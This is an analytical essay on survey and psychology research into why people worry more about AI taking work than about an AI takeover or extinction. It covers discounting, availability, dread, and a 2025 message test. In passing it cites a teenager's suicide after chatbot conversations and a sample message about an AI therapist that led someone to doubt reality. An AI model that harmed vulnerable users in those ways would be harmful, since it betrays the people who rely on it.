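Illustrators themselves report losses too. The Society of Authors, a UK trade union whose members include writers, illustrators and translators, received 787 responses to a survey in January 2024. *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing work to AI* (2024) reports that 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, 37% said it had reduced the value of their income, and 78% expected it to hurt their future income. These figures are almost three years old, and image generators were much weaker then, so they may well understate current losses. On the other hand, members who had lost work had more reason to reply.

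Payroll studies miss most novelists and illustrators. ADP's sample contains only full-time employees, and few of its firms have fewer than ten workers. An illustrator whose commissions fell from twelve covers a year to five would not appear in it, because she was never an employee. Steady employment across the economy is therefore reassuring about office workers, but it is very little evidence of how novelists and illustrators are doing.

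### Consent, craft and status

These workers think they are losing more than income. In the Cambridge survey, 59% of novelists said they knew that companies had used their work to train AI models without permission or payment. This grievance doesn't depend on any forecast. A novelist can object that a company copied her work without asking even if her sales haven't fallen and the resulting model writes badly.

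Some programmers have a similar complaint. For years they answered strangers' questions on Stack Overflow for free and got public credit for it. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) complains that chatbots still use those answers but don't always credit the people who wrote them. Stack Overflow has a financial interest in the matter, since it sells licences to its archive for use in AI. But the complaint is fair, and people who built a reputation by answering questions lose status when they lose the credit, even if their salary doesn't change.

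Programmers may also be losing the part of the job they enjoyed. The web developers in Greif's survey said AI tools generated 54% of their code in 2026, up from 28% in 2025. A developer who used to spend the day writing code may now spend much of it checking code written by AI. Scott Tolinski, a host of Syntax, finds working with AI more stressful because it gives him less control.

There is little evidence that AI is to blame for developers' low spirits in general. About two thirds of those who answered Devographics' question on their mental state had recently felt less motivated, and half had felt a reduced sense of accomplishment. Devographics had not asked this before, so nobody knows whether the figures are rising. The share who had suffered burnout at some point in their career was 62%, the same as the year before.

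These other losses matter when comparing the two fears, because someone who asks a novelist only about her income will underestimate how much she thinks AI is taking from her. The promise of new jobs may not comfort her much either, because even if she retrained as a nurse and earned more than she ever did from fiction, she would no longer be a novelist.

### Early-career mathematicians

Mathematicians became the latest group to face this in autumn 2026. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's mass release of results on October 6, so the mood may have worsened by the time the survey came out later that month.

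The mood had been better not long before. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, when Astra, OpenAI's next model family, was still internal. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. But some were prominent professors, who have much less to fear than a postdoc looking for a permanent job, so the contrast may reflect seniority as much as timing.

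Some younger mathematicians had expected the change. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), a Berkeley graduate student recalls a 2025 symposium where about 35 mathematicians tried to write the hardest mathematics test yet for AI. Each brought one or two research-level problems, and they found that OpenAI's stronger models at the time could solve many of these in 15 minutes.

The 70% figure measures fear about careers, not job losses. It doesn't show whether the same people also became more worried about an AI takeover. Among experts, AI's progress in mathematics made Christiano more worried about a takeover but left Klainerman sceptical.

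### Whether seeing AI up close makes people fear the larger risks

None of these results for programmers, novelists, illustrators or mathematicians directly compares fear of losing work with fear of an AI takeover or human extinction. The web developers' list comes closest, because job loss ranked above military use of AI. But "military use" could mean anything from a machine that starts a world war to software that helps an army order spare parts, and Greif notes that the Pentagon's use of AI was in the news when developers filled in the survey. Greif's impression is that developers think more about their next line of code than about doomsday, though the published ranking doesn't test this.

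The early-2026 YouGov poll with the question about "a technology" ending the human race also compared people who had ever worked in the technology industry with all American adults.

| Answer | Ever worked in technology | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 43% | 41% |
| Not concerned | 51% | 45% |
| A technology is already more intelligent than people | 20% | 19% |
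| This hasn't happened yet but is likely eventually | 54% | 46% |

The two-point difference in concern is too small to mean anything. If one respondent in ten had worked in technology, for example, the margin of error for that group would be about seven points. Technology workers were also more likely to give an opinion. Among respondents who gave one, 46% of technology workers were concerned, compared with 48% of all adults, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain.

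The question also did not mention AI. The group of technology workers includes both people who train language models and people who sold printers in 1998, so not everyone in it has worked closely with modern AI.

Among people with technology experience, 74% thought that a technology was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, compared with 65% of all adults. Yet they were no more worried about extinction. If the difference in expectations is real, familiarity with technology might make AI's progress easier to believe in while making the systems seem more ordinary.

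AI researchers see the technology up close, and few of them name existential risk as their main worry about AI. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% did, but only 7% named jobs. More named malicious use (11%) or misuse (10%), and some of them may have had mass-casualty attacks in mind.

The question allowed only one answer, so a researcher who thought extinction quite likely but misinformation more pressing would not be in the 3%. The survey also predates the break-ins and mathematical results of 2026. Some people terrified of AI presumably decided not to build it, while others joined the field to make it safer, so a survey of AI researchers can't separate the effect of seeing the technology from the views they already held.

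## The view that delay makes larger risks feel smaller

Delay looks like a more promising explanation than familiarity with AI, which is a poor predictor of who fears what. An illustrator who lost seven cover commissions this year is already poorer, whereas an AI takeover, if one happens, is still in the future. If people care less about an outcome the later they expect it, she could fully believe Christiano's warning and still worry more about her work.

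Psychologists and economists call this tendency temporal discounting. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) found it in all 61 countries studied, in a sample of 13,629 people. Americans, for example, chose between $500 immediately and $550 in a year. Those who took the $500 were then offered $600 as the later sum, and those who still took the $500 were offered $750. Average impatience was lowest in Japan and highest in Argentina, but impatience varied much more within countries than between them.

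The study used hypothetical money, and some of the impatience it found was prudent. Someone living with hyperinflation is right to take the cash now, and discounting of gains was extreme in countries where prices were rising that fast. Still, the finding held up in 61 countries, which few psychological findings do, so it is reasonable to expect people to discount AI's harms too. It is harder to say whether they discount those harms steeply enough to fear them less than present job disruption.

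### How steeply people discount

Under exponential discounting, an outcome t years away gets a weight of δ^t, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.9, a harm one year away gets 90% of the weight of the same harm today, a harm two years away gets 81%, and a harm three years away gets 73%. Each additional year of delay reduces the weight by the same percentage, so a person who discounts this way never changes her mind just because time has passed.

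Real people do change their minds. In a 1981 experiment described in Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies*, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need later to make waiting as attractive as $15 today. The median answers were $30 after three months, $60 after one year and $100 after three years. A dollar in a year was therefore worth 25 cents today. If people discounted by the same 75% every year, a dollar in three years would be worth less than two cents today, but by their answers it was worth 15 cents.

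Hyperbolic discounting fits these answers better. It gives an outcome after a delay t a weight of 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. The table compares the two formulas, with δ and k chosen to match the one-year answer.

| Delay | Weight implied by people's answers | Exponential, δ = 0.25 | Hyperbolic, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| One year | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
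| Three years | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In hyperbolic discounting, the weight people give to an outcome drops quickly at first and slowly afterwards as the delay grows. Most of the drop happens early enough to affect next year's job loss too, which weakens the idea that people ignore distant risks because of delay.

Economists often use a simpler formula for the same impatience, called present bias. An outcome now has a weight of 1, and an outcome t years away has a weight of βδ^t, where β (beta) is a one-off penalty for any delay and δ (delta) is the discount for each year of waiting. A common illustration uses β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95. A person with these values would take $500 now over $550 in a year, but would choose $550 in two years over $500 in one. The extra $50 requires waiting a year longer in both cases, but she gives up money today only in the first.

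Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. Prices in financial markets imply rates below 10% a year, while the one-year answer in Thaler's study implies 139%.

### Losses and dread

Thaler's $15 question was about receiving money, but job loss and AI takeovers are losses, which people usually discount less than gains. Someone may prefer receiving $500 now to receiving $550 in a year, but also prefer paying $500 now to paying $550 in a year. A consistently impatient person would put off the payment. Ruggeri and colleagues found this inconsistency in 40% of their participants. In 49 of the 61 countries, it was the most common of the five inconsistencies they tested.

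Thaler estimated that people discounted gains at three to ten times the rate for losses, according to *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?* More recently, *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* found that cigarette smokers also discounted gains more steeply than losses. But people still discount losses. *Introducing Upfront Money Can Decrease Discounting in Intertemporal Choices with Losses* lists climate change, substance abuse and excessive borrowing among the problems that result from discounting.

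Some harms even seem worse the longer people have to wait for them. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (2013), Story, Vlaev and colleagues had volunteers choose between painful electric shocks at different times, up to about 15 minutes away, and then delivered the shocks. The volunteers picked the later option only 29% of the time, and in about a third of their choices they accepted more shocks than they had to. Eight of the 33 always took the sooner pain, however many shocks it involved. They apparently found waiting so unpleasant that they preferred to get the pain over with.

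The electric shocks are a loose analogy, because nobody wants an AI takeover sooner to get it over with. They are still relevant because, in the model that best fitted the volunteers' choices, dread grew stronger as the shock approached. If fear of AI works similarly, a catastrophe three years away would cause a great deal of dread in total, but less of it today than a catastrophe next week would. Pollsters ask how concerned people are today, so a person could consider the later harm just as bad and still report less worry about it.

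### A job loss next year and a catastrophe in three years

Suppose a programmer is certain that she will lose her job in one year and that a catastrophe 100 times as harmful will happen in three years. Under exponential discounting, each year of delay multiplies a harm's weight by δ, so if the job loss is a harm of 1, it feels like δ and the catastrophe feels like 100δ³. The job loss feels worse only if δ is below 0.1, which means she discounts harms by more than 90% for each year of delay. At that rate, she would hardly worry about losing her job next year either, because that harm would also lose more than 90% of its weight.

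Thaler's figures suggest that people discount harms much less. A third to a tenth of 139% is about 46% to 14%. At those rates, a harm would keep 63% to 87% of its weight after a year. This calculation is rough because the ratio and the 139% come from different questions, but even 63% is far above 10%.

Hyperbolic discounting can't reverse the order in this example. The job loss has a weight of 1/(1+k) and the catastrophe has a weight of 1/(1+3k), so the catastrophe's weight is always more than a third of the job loss's, however large k is. The catastrophe would always feel more than 33 times as bad to the programmer as the job loss.

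The delay view does better if she is losing her job right now, because the job loss is then not discounted at all. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the catastrophe has a weight of 0.7 × 0.95³, or 0.60, so it feels like 60, compared with 1 for the job loss. Hyperbolic discounting could now make the job loss feel larger, but only if k is above 33, and a person with such a k would rather have $15 today than $500 in a year.

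The harm of 100 is arbitrary. It is far too low if she counts everyone an AI takeover would affect, though it may be about right if she thinks only of herself. Delay alone can't plausibly make her fear job loss more than a catastrophe she believes is near and much worse.

A longer delay could explain why people who expect the catastrophe in mid-century fear job loss more, at least if they discount exponentially. If the catastrophe comes in 2050, the date by which Forecasting Research's median expert expected AGI, and the job loss still comes next year, the two feel equally bad at a δ of about 0.82. At that rate, a harm loses 18% of its weight with each year of delay, which is well within the range suggested by Thaler's figures. With hyperbolic discounting, the catastrophe would still feel more than four times as bad as the job loss.

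Doubt about whether the catastrophe will happen also matters more than its delay. If the programmer is losing her job now and ignores delay, she should worry more about the job only if the chance of the catastrophe is below 1%. If she gives the catastrophe a weight of 0.60 because it is delayed, that threshold rises to 1.7%. Discounting would change which risk should worry people more only if they put the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 1.7%.

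Present bias may be better at explaining why worried people do nothing. Suppose that joining a protest takes a worried person an effort of 8 and would prevent a harm of 10 in a year's time. With the same β and δ, the harm feels like 6.65 today, which is less than the effort, so she stays at home if the protest is today. If the protest is next month, present bias shrinks the effort to about 5.6, and she sincerely plans to go. On the day, the effort feels like 8 again, and she stays at home. She could tell pollsters for years that she was very concerned without ever going to a protest.

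### When people expect each harm

Few surveys have asked people when they expect mass unemployment and when they expect humans to lose control of AI. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) asked 1,026 Swedes both questions between June and October 2024.

| When Swedes expected it | Very large increase in unemployment | Superintelligence beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
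| Within 10 years | 27.8% | 9.5% |
| In 11 to 20 years | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| In more than 20 years | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| Never | 59.1% | 66.1% |

About two thirds of Swedes who foresaw mass unemployment expected it within ten years, while just over a quarter of those who foresaw uncontrollable superintelligence expected it that soon. This is good evidence for one part of the delay view, that the larger risk seems further away.

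But the most common answer to both questions was "never". The 66% of Swedes who thought AI would never escape human control did not expect a catastrophe, so they were not discounting a distant one. Only a quarter of the people invited completed the survey. It also predates the events of 2026, so Swedes may well expect both harms sooner now.

Americans seem to expect powerful AI much earlier. In a 2023 survey (Pauketat, Manoli, et al., 2024), the median guess was two years for AGI and five for superintelligence, excluding people who thought these would never arrive. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that in 2025, 49% of US adults surveyed expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and people who expect superhuman AI within five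 years may not expect a disaster that soon. Still, if about half of Americans expect the technology within five years, the delay is probably too short to explain why they worry more about jobs.

Differences in perceived risk also remain when a survey gives every outcome the same time frame. Hoes and Gilardi's respondents rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, even though the question covered the next ten years for both. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) had 1,100 Germans each judge 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade, from creating jobs to seeing humans as a threat. Some outcomes still seemed much riskier than others, and delay can't explain that difference.

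A long delay also doesn't stop people from worrying about jobs. Most of the public's worry about AI and work is about future losses, and Pew asked people to look 20 years ahead. If people cared little about the future, much of this worry shouldn't exist.

### Distance and abstraction

Delay might also change how people picture an event, regardless of how much weight they give it. Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. Distance here means psychological distance, or how far away something feels in time, place, social relation or likelihood.

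*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Trope and Liberman's theory with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you might think about well-dressed people and the value of celebrating love, but the day before, you think about what to wear and how to get there from your hotel. According to the theory, such differences affect what people decide and do.

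An AI takeover seems distant in nearly every way. It hasn't happened, many people think it never will, and it would happen to humanity in general. The illustrator lost her cover work this year, and she can name the publisher. If people respond less strongly to abstract events, we would expect them to worry more about the lost work than about a takeover. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) describe the same concern about climate change, that people may do less about it because it seems abstract and distant.

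The theory has not done well in its largest test. Calderon and colleagues repeated its basic experiments with 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories. They measured abstraction by whether people described an action by its purpose or by its steps. For example, you could describe locking a door as securing the house or as turning a key. Distance in time shifted these answers by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92, a very large effect, in Liberman and Trope's original 1998 experiment.

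The results for the other kinds of distance were no better. Physical distance had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55 in an earlier study, and likelihood had an effect of 0.03. Social distance had the opposite effect from the one predicted, but almost no effect once Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how pleasant the answers sounded.

These experiments tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly, but not whether thinking abstractly makes them care less. The participants were also under 22 on average, and they judged ordinary actions rather than disasters. People may still picture an AI takeover only vaguely, but its date is probably not the main reason, because moving an event further into the future barely changes how people think about it.

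### What happened when campaigners made climate change feel closer

Climate change is a more realistic test, because campaigners have spent years trying to make it feel closer. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews the evidence and concludes that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby, so the campaigners' effort may have been largely unnecessary.

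Their review covered 27 opinion polls. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that in one poll, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents thought climate change was affecting their everyday lives. Other polls gave much lower figures, such as the 21% of Britons who said it had already affected them significantly. *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (UNSW, 2023) notes that even in 1997, almost half of Americans in one poll thought climate change had begun.

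Feeling close to climate change didn't reliably make people act, either. Some studies in the review found that people who saw it as distant did less about it, while others found no relationship. In a few, people who thought it mainly harmed faraway places supported climate policies more strongly, perhaps because they were thinking about justice rather than their own safety. Van Valkengoed and colleagues examined 30 experimental studies and found little evidence that making climate change feel closer led to more action.

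People who feel further from climate change tend to do less about it, which helps explain why the idea seemed so plausible. *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis, found a modest correlation of −0.24 between distance and action across 40 studies that measured both. But in 34 experimental studies with 57,855 participants, attempts to make climate change feel closer had an average effect of only 0.03 on the same scale. People who already care about climate change may come to see it as close, which would produce the correlation even if distance had no effect on action.

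*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a trial with 59,440 people in 63 countries, had similar results. Of 11 ways to persuade people, reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change the most, but only by 2.3%. None of the 11 increased the effort people put into a task that led to tree planting.

How distant a risk feels may affect people's reasons more than their conclusions. In two experiments, *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* found that people who focused on nearby effects relied more on fear when judging the risk, while people who focused on distant effects relied more on how sceptical they were. If the same applies to AI, making a takeover feel closer might frighten people who already find it plausible but have less effect on those who don't.

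Climate change may be a poor test of this view. If people already think climate change is here, a video about local floods can't make it feel much closer, which would explain why such videos have little effect. There is more room to make an AI takeover feel closer, because nobody has seen one. Langlais and colleagues also found larger effects in experiments that changed several kinds of distance at once, so some of the earlier attempts may have been too weak.

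### Experiments that change the date

The most direct test of the delay view is to give people different dates for the same risk and see whether nearer dates worry them more. Menon and Zhang did this for job loss in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, such as software engineers, teachers and nurses, each by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group got no date.

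Forecasts with nearer dates generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Reading any of the three forecasts did raise concern about technological unemployment, so people were paying attention.

Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly increased worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). This is odd because the question was about losing a job within the next decade, as ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* points out. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 more believable than the earlier dates. The survey took place in March 2024, when someone told to expect mass automation by 2026 could see little sign of it at the office.

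The forecasts barely changed people's estimates of when job losses would come, which weakens the experiment as a test of delay. Most participants who read "2026" were not really imagining a harm two years away. The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes to alarm the public by announcing an early date, since people may not believe it. Forecasts of very rapid change might be more credible after the events of 2026, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

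No published experiment appears to have varied the date of an AI takeover, either. A good experiment would tell randomly assigned groups that experts see a serious risk by 2029, 2040 or 2100, then ask how likely they think a takeover is, when they expect it and how much they worry. Without the questions about likelihood and timing, researchers couldn't tell whether people who worried little about the 2029 date didn't care about the near future or didn't believe the forecast.

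A more elaborate method can make unfamiliar risks feel much closer. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some participants spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about their own lives during a future event. The event was a 14-month wait for a specialist because of cuts to science funding in one experiment (1,007 participants) and a cyberattack on satellites in another (894 participants). Others read an expert's story about the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated.

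| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policies, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policies, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

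The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but only satellite security gained much support. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because science funding is the more polarizing issue. If they are right, support for preventing an AI takeover might now be harder to raise, as it was for science funding, because liberals and conservatives have come to disagree so much about the risk. But the stories tended to have larger effects on people who knew little about the issue, and most people have probably never thought through what a takeover would mean for them.

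Neither experiment measured fear, and the writing did far more than shorten a delay. People put their own doctors, families and commutes into the stories, so the system may have worked by giving them details they could picture.

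## The view that people fear what they can picture and have experienced

The personal stories people wrote for Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest another explanation, that fear depends on how easily people can picture a harm. Job disruption is easy to picture and some people have been through it, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Suppose a publisher emails an illustrator that it will make its next cover with an image generator. She tells her friends, who tell other illustrators. When one of them wonders whether AI will take his work too, he immediately remembers her story and a few he has read online, so losing work feels likely and he worries about it. When he wonders whether AI systems will take control from humans, he can't remember any cases, so it feels unlikely and he thinks about something else.

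### The availability heuristic

The second illustrator is using the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, showed how it can mislead people. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people thought that most of them were more common in first place. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask".

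The heuristic usually works, because common events are generally easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples memorable. *Availability*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought that murder was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. One likely reason is that people talk more about murders.

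People have no examples to recall of an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people instead try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. If no reasonable story comes to mind, they conclude that the event is impossible or very unlikely. Many people would struggle to explain how a chatbot that helps them write emails could end up overpowering an army.

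Past experience can also limit the size of the harms people imagine. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study of flood plains, where people seemed to worry only about floods no larger than those they had recently experienced. Someone who has seen AI take commissions and fake a politician's voice might likewise expect more of the same, but nothing on the scale of a takeover.

Retelling spreads examples well beyond the people who were harmed. In a group chat of ten illustrators, one lost commission gives all ten an example to remember. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives retelling by friends and the media as one reason that hazards experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. For AI job losses, the media probably matter more than friends, because about three quarters of Americans told YouGov they didn't know anyone who had lost work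 or pay to AI.

### Harms to oneself

People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this makes warnings about an AI takeover hard to absorb, because nothing in anyone's life resembles, for example, a swarm of tiny machines taking people apart. Most adults can relate a warning about jobs to their own work.

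The experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues offer some support for this view. In the one on science funding, people who wrote about their own long wait for a specialist felt closer to the issue than people who read the expert's vivid story about a girl whose cancer doctors had cured with a new therapy. Across both experiments, feeling that the issue was relevant to one's own life accounted for most of the link between writing the story and supporting the policy. Absorption in the story added almost nothing by itself. This analysis is correlational, so something else could have made people both feel closer to the issue and support the policy.

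But in YouGov's spring survey, people were much less worried about their own jobs than about other people's. If personal relevance were the main cause of fear, we would expect the reverse. Perhaps most workers think their own job is safe. In that case, their fear depends more on how likely they think a harm is than on how directly it would affect them.

### Fear as a feeling

Salience might also make people more afraid of a harm without changing how likely they think it is. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people react to risks emotionally as well as by weighing likelihood and severity, and that the two reactions often differ. For example, many people fear plane crashes but not car accidents, even though they know car accidents are more likely. When feelings and judgement conflict, people often act on their feelings.

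Vividness is one of the main reasons people fear a risk. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance against death from all possible causes, which include terrorism. YouGov's 2023 poll found the same inconsistency, with more respondents concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons than about extinction in general.

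Flood insurance is a better parallel for the illustrators. It is hard to sell, even at heavily subsidized prices, but people who have been in a flood or know someone who has are much more likely to buy it. This remains true after researchers account for how likely people think a future flood is, so knowing a flood victim apparently makes people more cautious even when it doesn't change their forecast. Similarly, an illustrator could think a lost commission and an AI takeover are equally likely and still worry more about the commission.

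Strong feelings also make people less sensitive to probability. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues report, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid losing $20 or receiving a brief but painful electric shock.

| Chance that it happens | Price to avoid losing $20 | Price to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

The price people would pay to avoid losing the $20 rose eighteenfold as the loss became more likely, while the price they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. If people reacted to an AI takeover as they did to the shock, even a 1% chance would frighten them badly. But they may react as they did to the $20, because "loss of human control" is an abstract phrase that doesn't make people wince. A small chance of losing a job they love could then frighten them more than a larger chance of a takeover.

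### Learning from experience and from descriptions

People treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) describes two experiments in which people chose between a certain payment and a gamble with the same average payoff. In one experiment, they learned the odds by drawing cards from two decks for as long as they liked, while in the other they saw the odds in pie charts. Both groups then drew a card for real money.

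| Certain payment | Gamble | Chose the certain payment after drawing cards | Chose it after seeing the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 90% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 10% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | 68% | 40% |

In the first choice, the rare event was getting nothing. Most people who had drawn cards took the gamble, as if that event hardly mattered, while most people who had seen the odds avoided the gamble. In the second choice, the rare event was winning $10, and again it had less influence on people who had learned from experience. People give too little weight to rare events they learn about from experience and too much to rare events described to them.

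People give rare events too little weight because recent experiences count for more, and a rare event has probably not happened recently. Some people who drew only a few cards never saw the rare one. But people give a rare event too much weight just after it has happened.

Weber thinks this is one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent may decide against a common childhood vaccine after reading that up to one child in 1,000 gets a high fever following it and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. A doctor has the same figures but also remembers thousands of children who were fine after getting it.

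Weber used this research to explain why climate change didn't frighten most people in 2006. Few Americans had noticed any serious effects, so their experience reassured them. Scientists who worked in the Arctic or on Pacific islands had seen the effects, and they were also more used to relying on statistics. Weber expected experience to eventually alarm everyone else, though perhaps too late to prevent the damage.

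Most people's experience of AI is similarly reassuring. Someone who has asked a chatbot a thousand questions has seen it make mistakes but has never seen it try to seize power. An illustrator who has lost seven cover commissions this year, however, has recent experience of job disruption. Reassuring experience with AI may be why people who have worked in technology are no more worried about extinction than others, although they are somewhat more likely to expect machines to surpass human intelligence.

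The card experiments are less helpful in explaining why warnings about an AI takeover don't frighten people more. People know about takeovers only from descriptions, and participants in the experiments gave too much weight to rare events that were described to them. Weber recognized that people don't always do this, since those who turn down subsidized flood insurance seem to ignore a small risk completely. She suggested that people exaggerate a described risk if it arouses dread and ignore it otherwise, but she had no direct test of this. A takeover also might not be a rare event, since Christiano puts the probability near 50% if AI development continues as fast as possible.

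Weber proposed showing people concrete simulations of what climate change would do to places they care about. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested something similar by having people read emotional letters about the climate from someone in the future. The letters stirred people's emotions but didn't make them more likely to act on climate change. A letter from the reader's own future child worked no better than one from a stranger, which also counts against the idea that personal relevance is what matters. So vivid descriptions can probably increase worry, but they don't reliably increase willingness to act.

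### The 2025 message test

Trippenbach and colleagues made the most direct comparison of messages about jobs and extinction. On October 20–21, 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would most persuade them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

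The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times in 3,500 appearances would score 0.2.

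This method makes people choose between messages, whereas many would give high marks to everything if they rated each message from one to ten. But the scores are only relative. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the average score is always zero, and some messages must score below it even if people find all 18 persuasive.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, with existential risk last. The summary exaggerates when it says that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, since people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

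Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to risks that feel concrete and immediate. This fits the salience view, but the study measured how persuasive messages are rather than how afraid people are, and the two can differ a lot. The paper also cites polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and a five-country survey in which 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs. If people worried about both to a similar degree and still found the messages about jobs more compelling, they may have thought that a petition could save jobs but not stop an AI takeover.

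Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, written as if by someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality. Without it, the theme's average was about zero. A better message about extinction might also have scored much higher. The therapist message is some evidence against the salience view, because it was among the easiest to picture yet scored poorly. According to the paper, vivid storytelling did worse than plain statements of tangible risks.

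The researchers had an interest in the result. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, all of which campaign or advise on AI. They were looking for messages that would mobilize the public, and they argue that warnings about extinction don't work. But they take the risk of extinction seriously themselves, so they had little reason to want those warnings to fail. The date of the test is a bigger problem, because it took place almost a year before the polls of autumn 2026, in which most Americans were concerned about human survival, and the ranking may have changed since.

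Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more in August 2025, after news about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This fits research cited by Loewenstein and colleagues showing that warnings about particular people work better than warnings that give statistics. But people search for whatever is in the news, and someone afraid of AI has no particular reason to search for "AI extinction".

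The paper also cites people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth as explanations. According to the paper, nobody has directly tested whether any of these psychological effects, including self-reference, shape how people respond to warnings about AI.

### Why people should dread an AI takeover more

Research on how people perceive hazards gives a strong reason to expect them to fear larger near-future AI risks more than present job disruption. *Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, compared 81 hazards, from everyday activities to nuclear accidents. As Weber explains, people's judgements of 15 characteristics of these hazards mostly reflected two factors. The first is dread, which is high for hazards that people can't control and that could be catastrophic, such as nuclear fallout and nerve gas. The second is how unknown the risk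 is, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to detect or slow to cause harm, such as genetic engineering. People tend to fear hazards that score highly on these factors, even when few deaths are expected.

An AI takeover would score about as highly as any risk could. It would be uncontrollable by definition, it would affect everyone, and it has never happened. Even its delay should make it more frightening, because delayed harm makes a risk seem more unknown. By contrast, losing a commission is a familiar misfortune that harms one household, and the illustrator can respond, for example by looking for other clients.

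One reply is that Slovic's method measures how people feel about hazards when a researcher asks about them, while salience determines which hazards they think about the rest of the time. This explains well why 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival while people rank AI low among public problems. It doesn't explain why YouGov found concern about jobs 31 points higher than concern about extinction, because YouGov asked about both.

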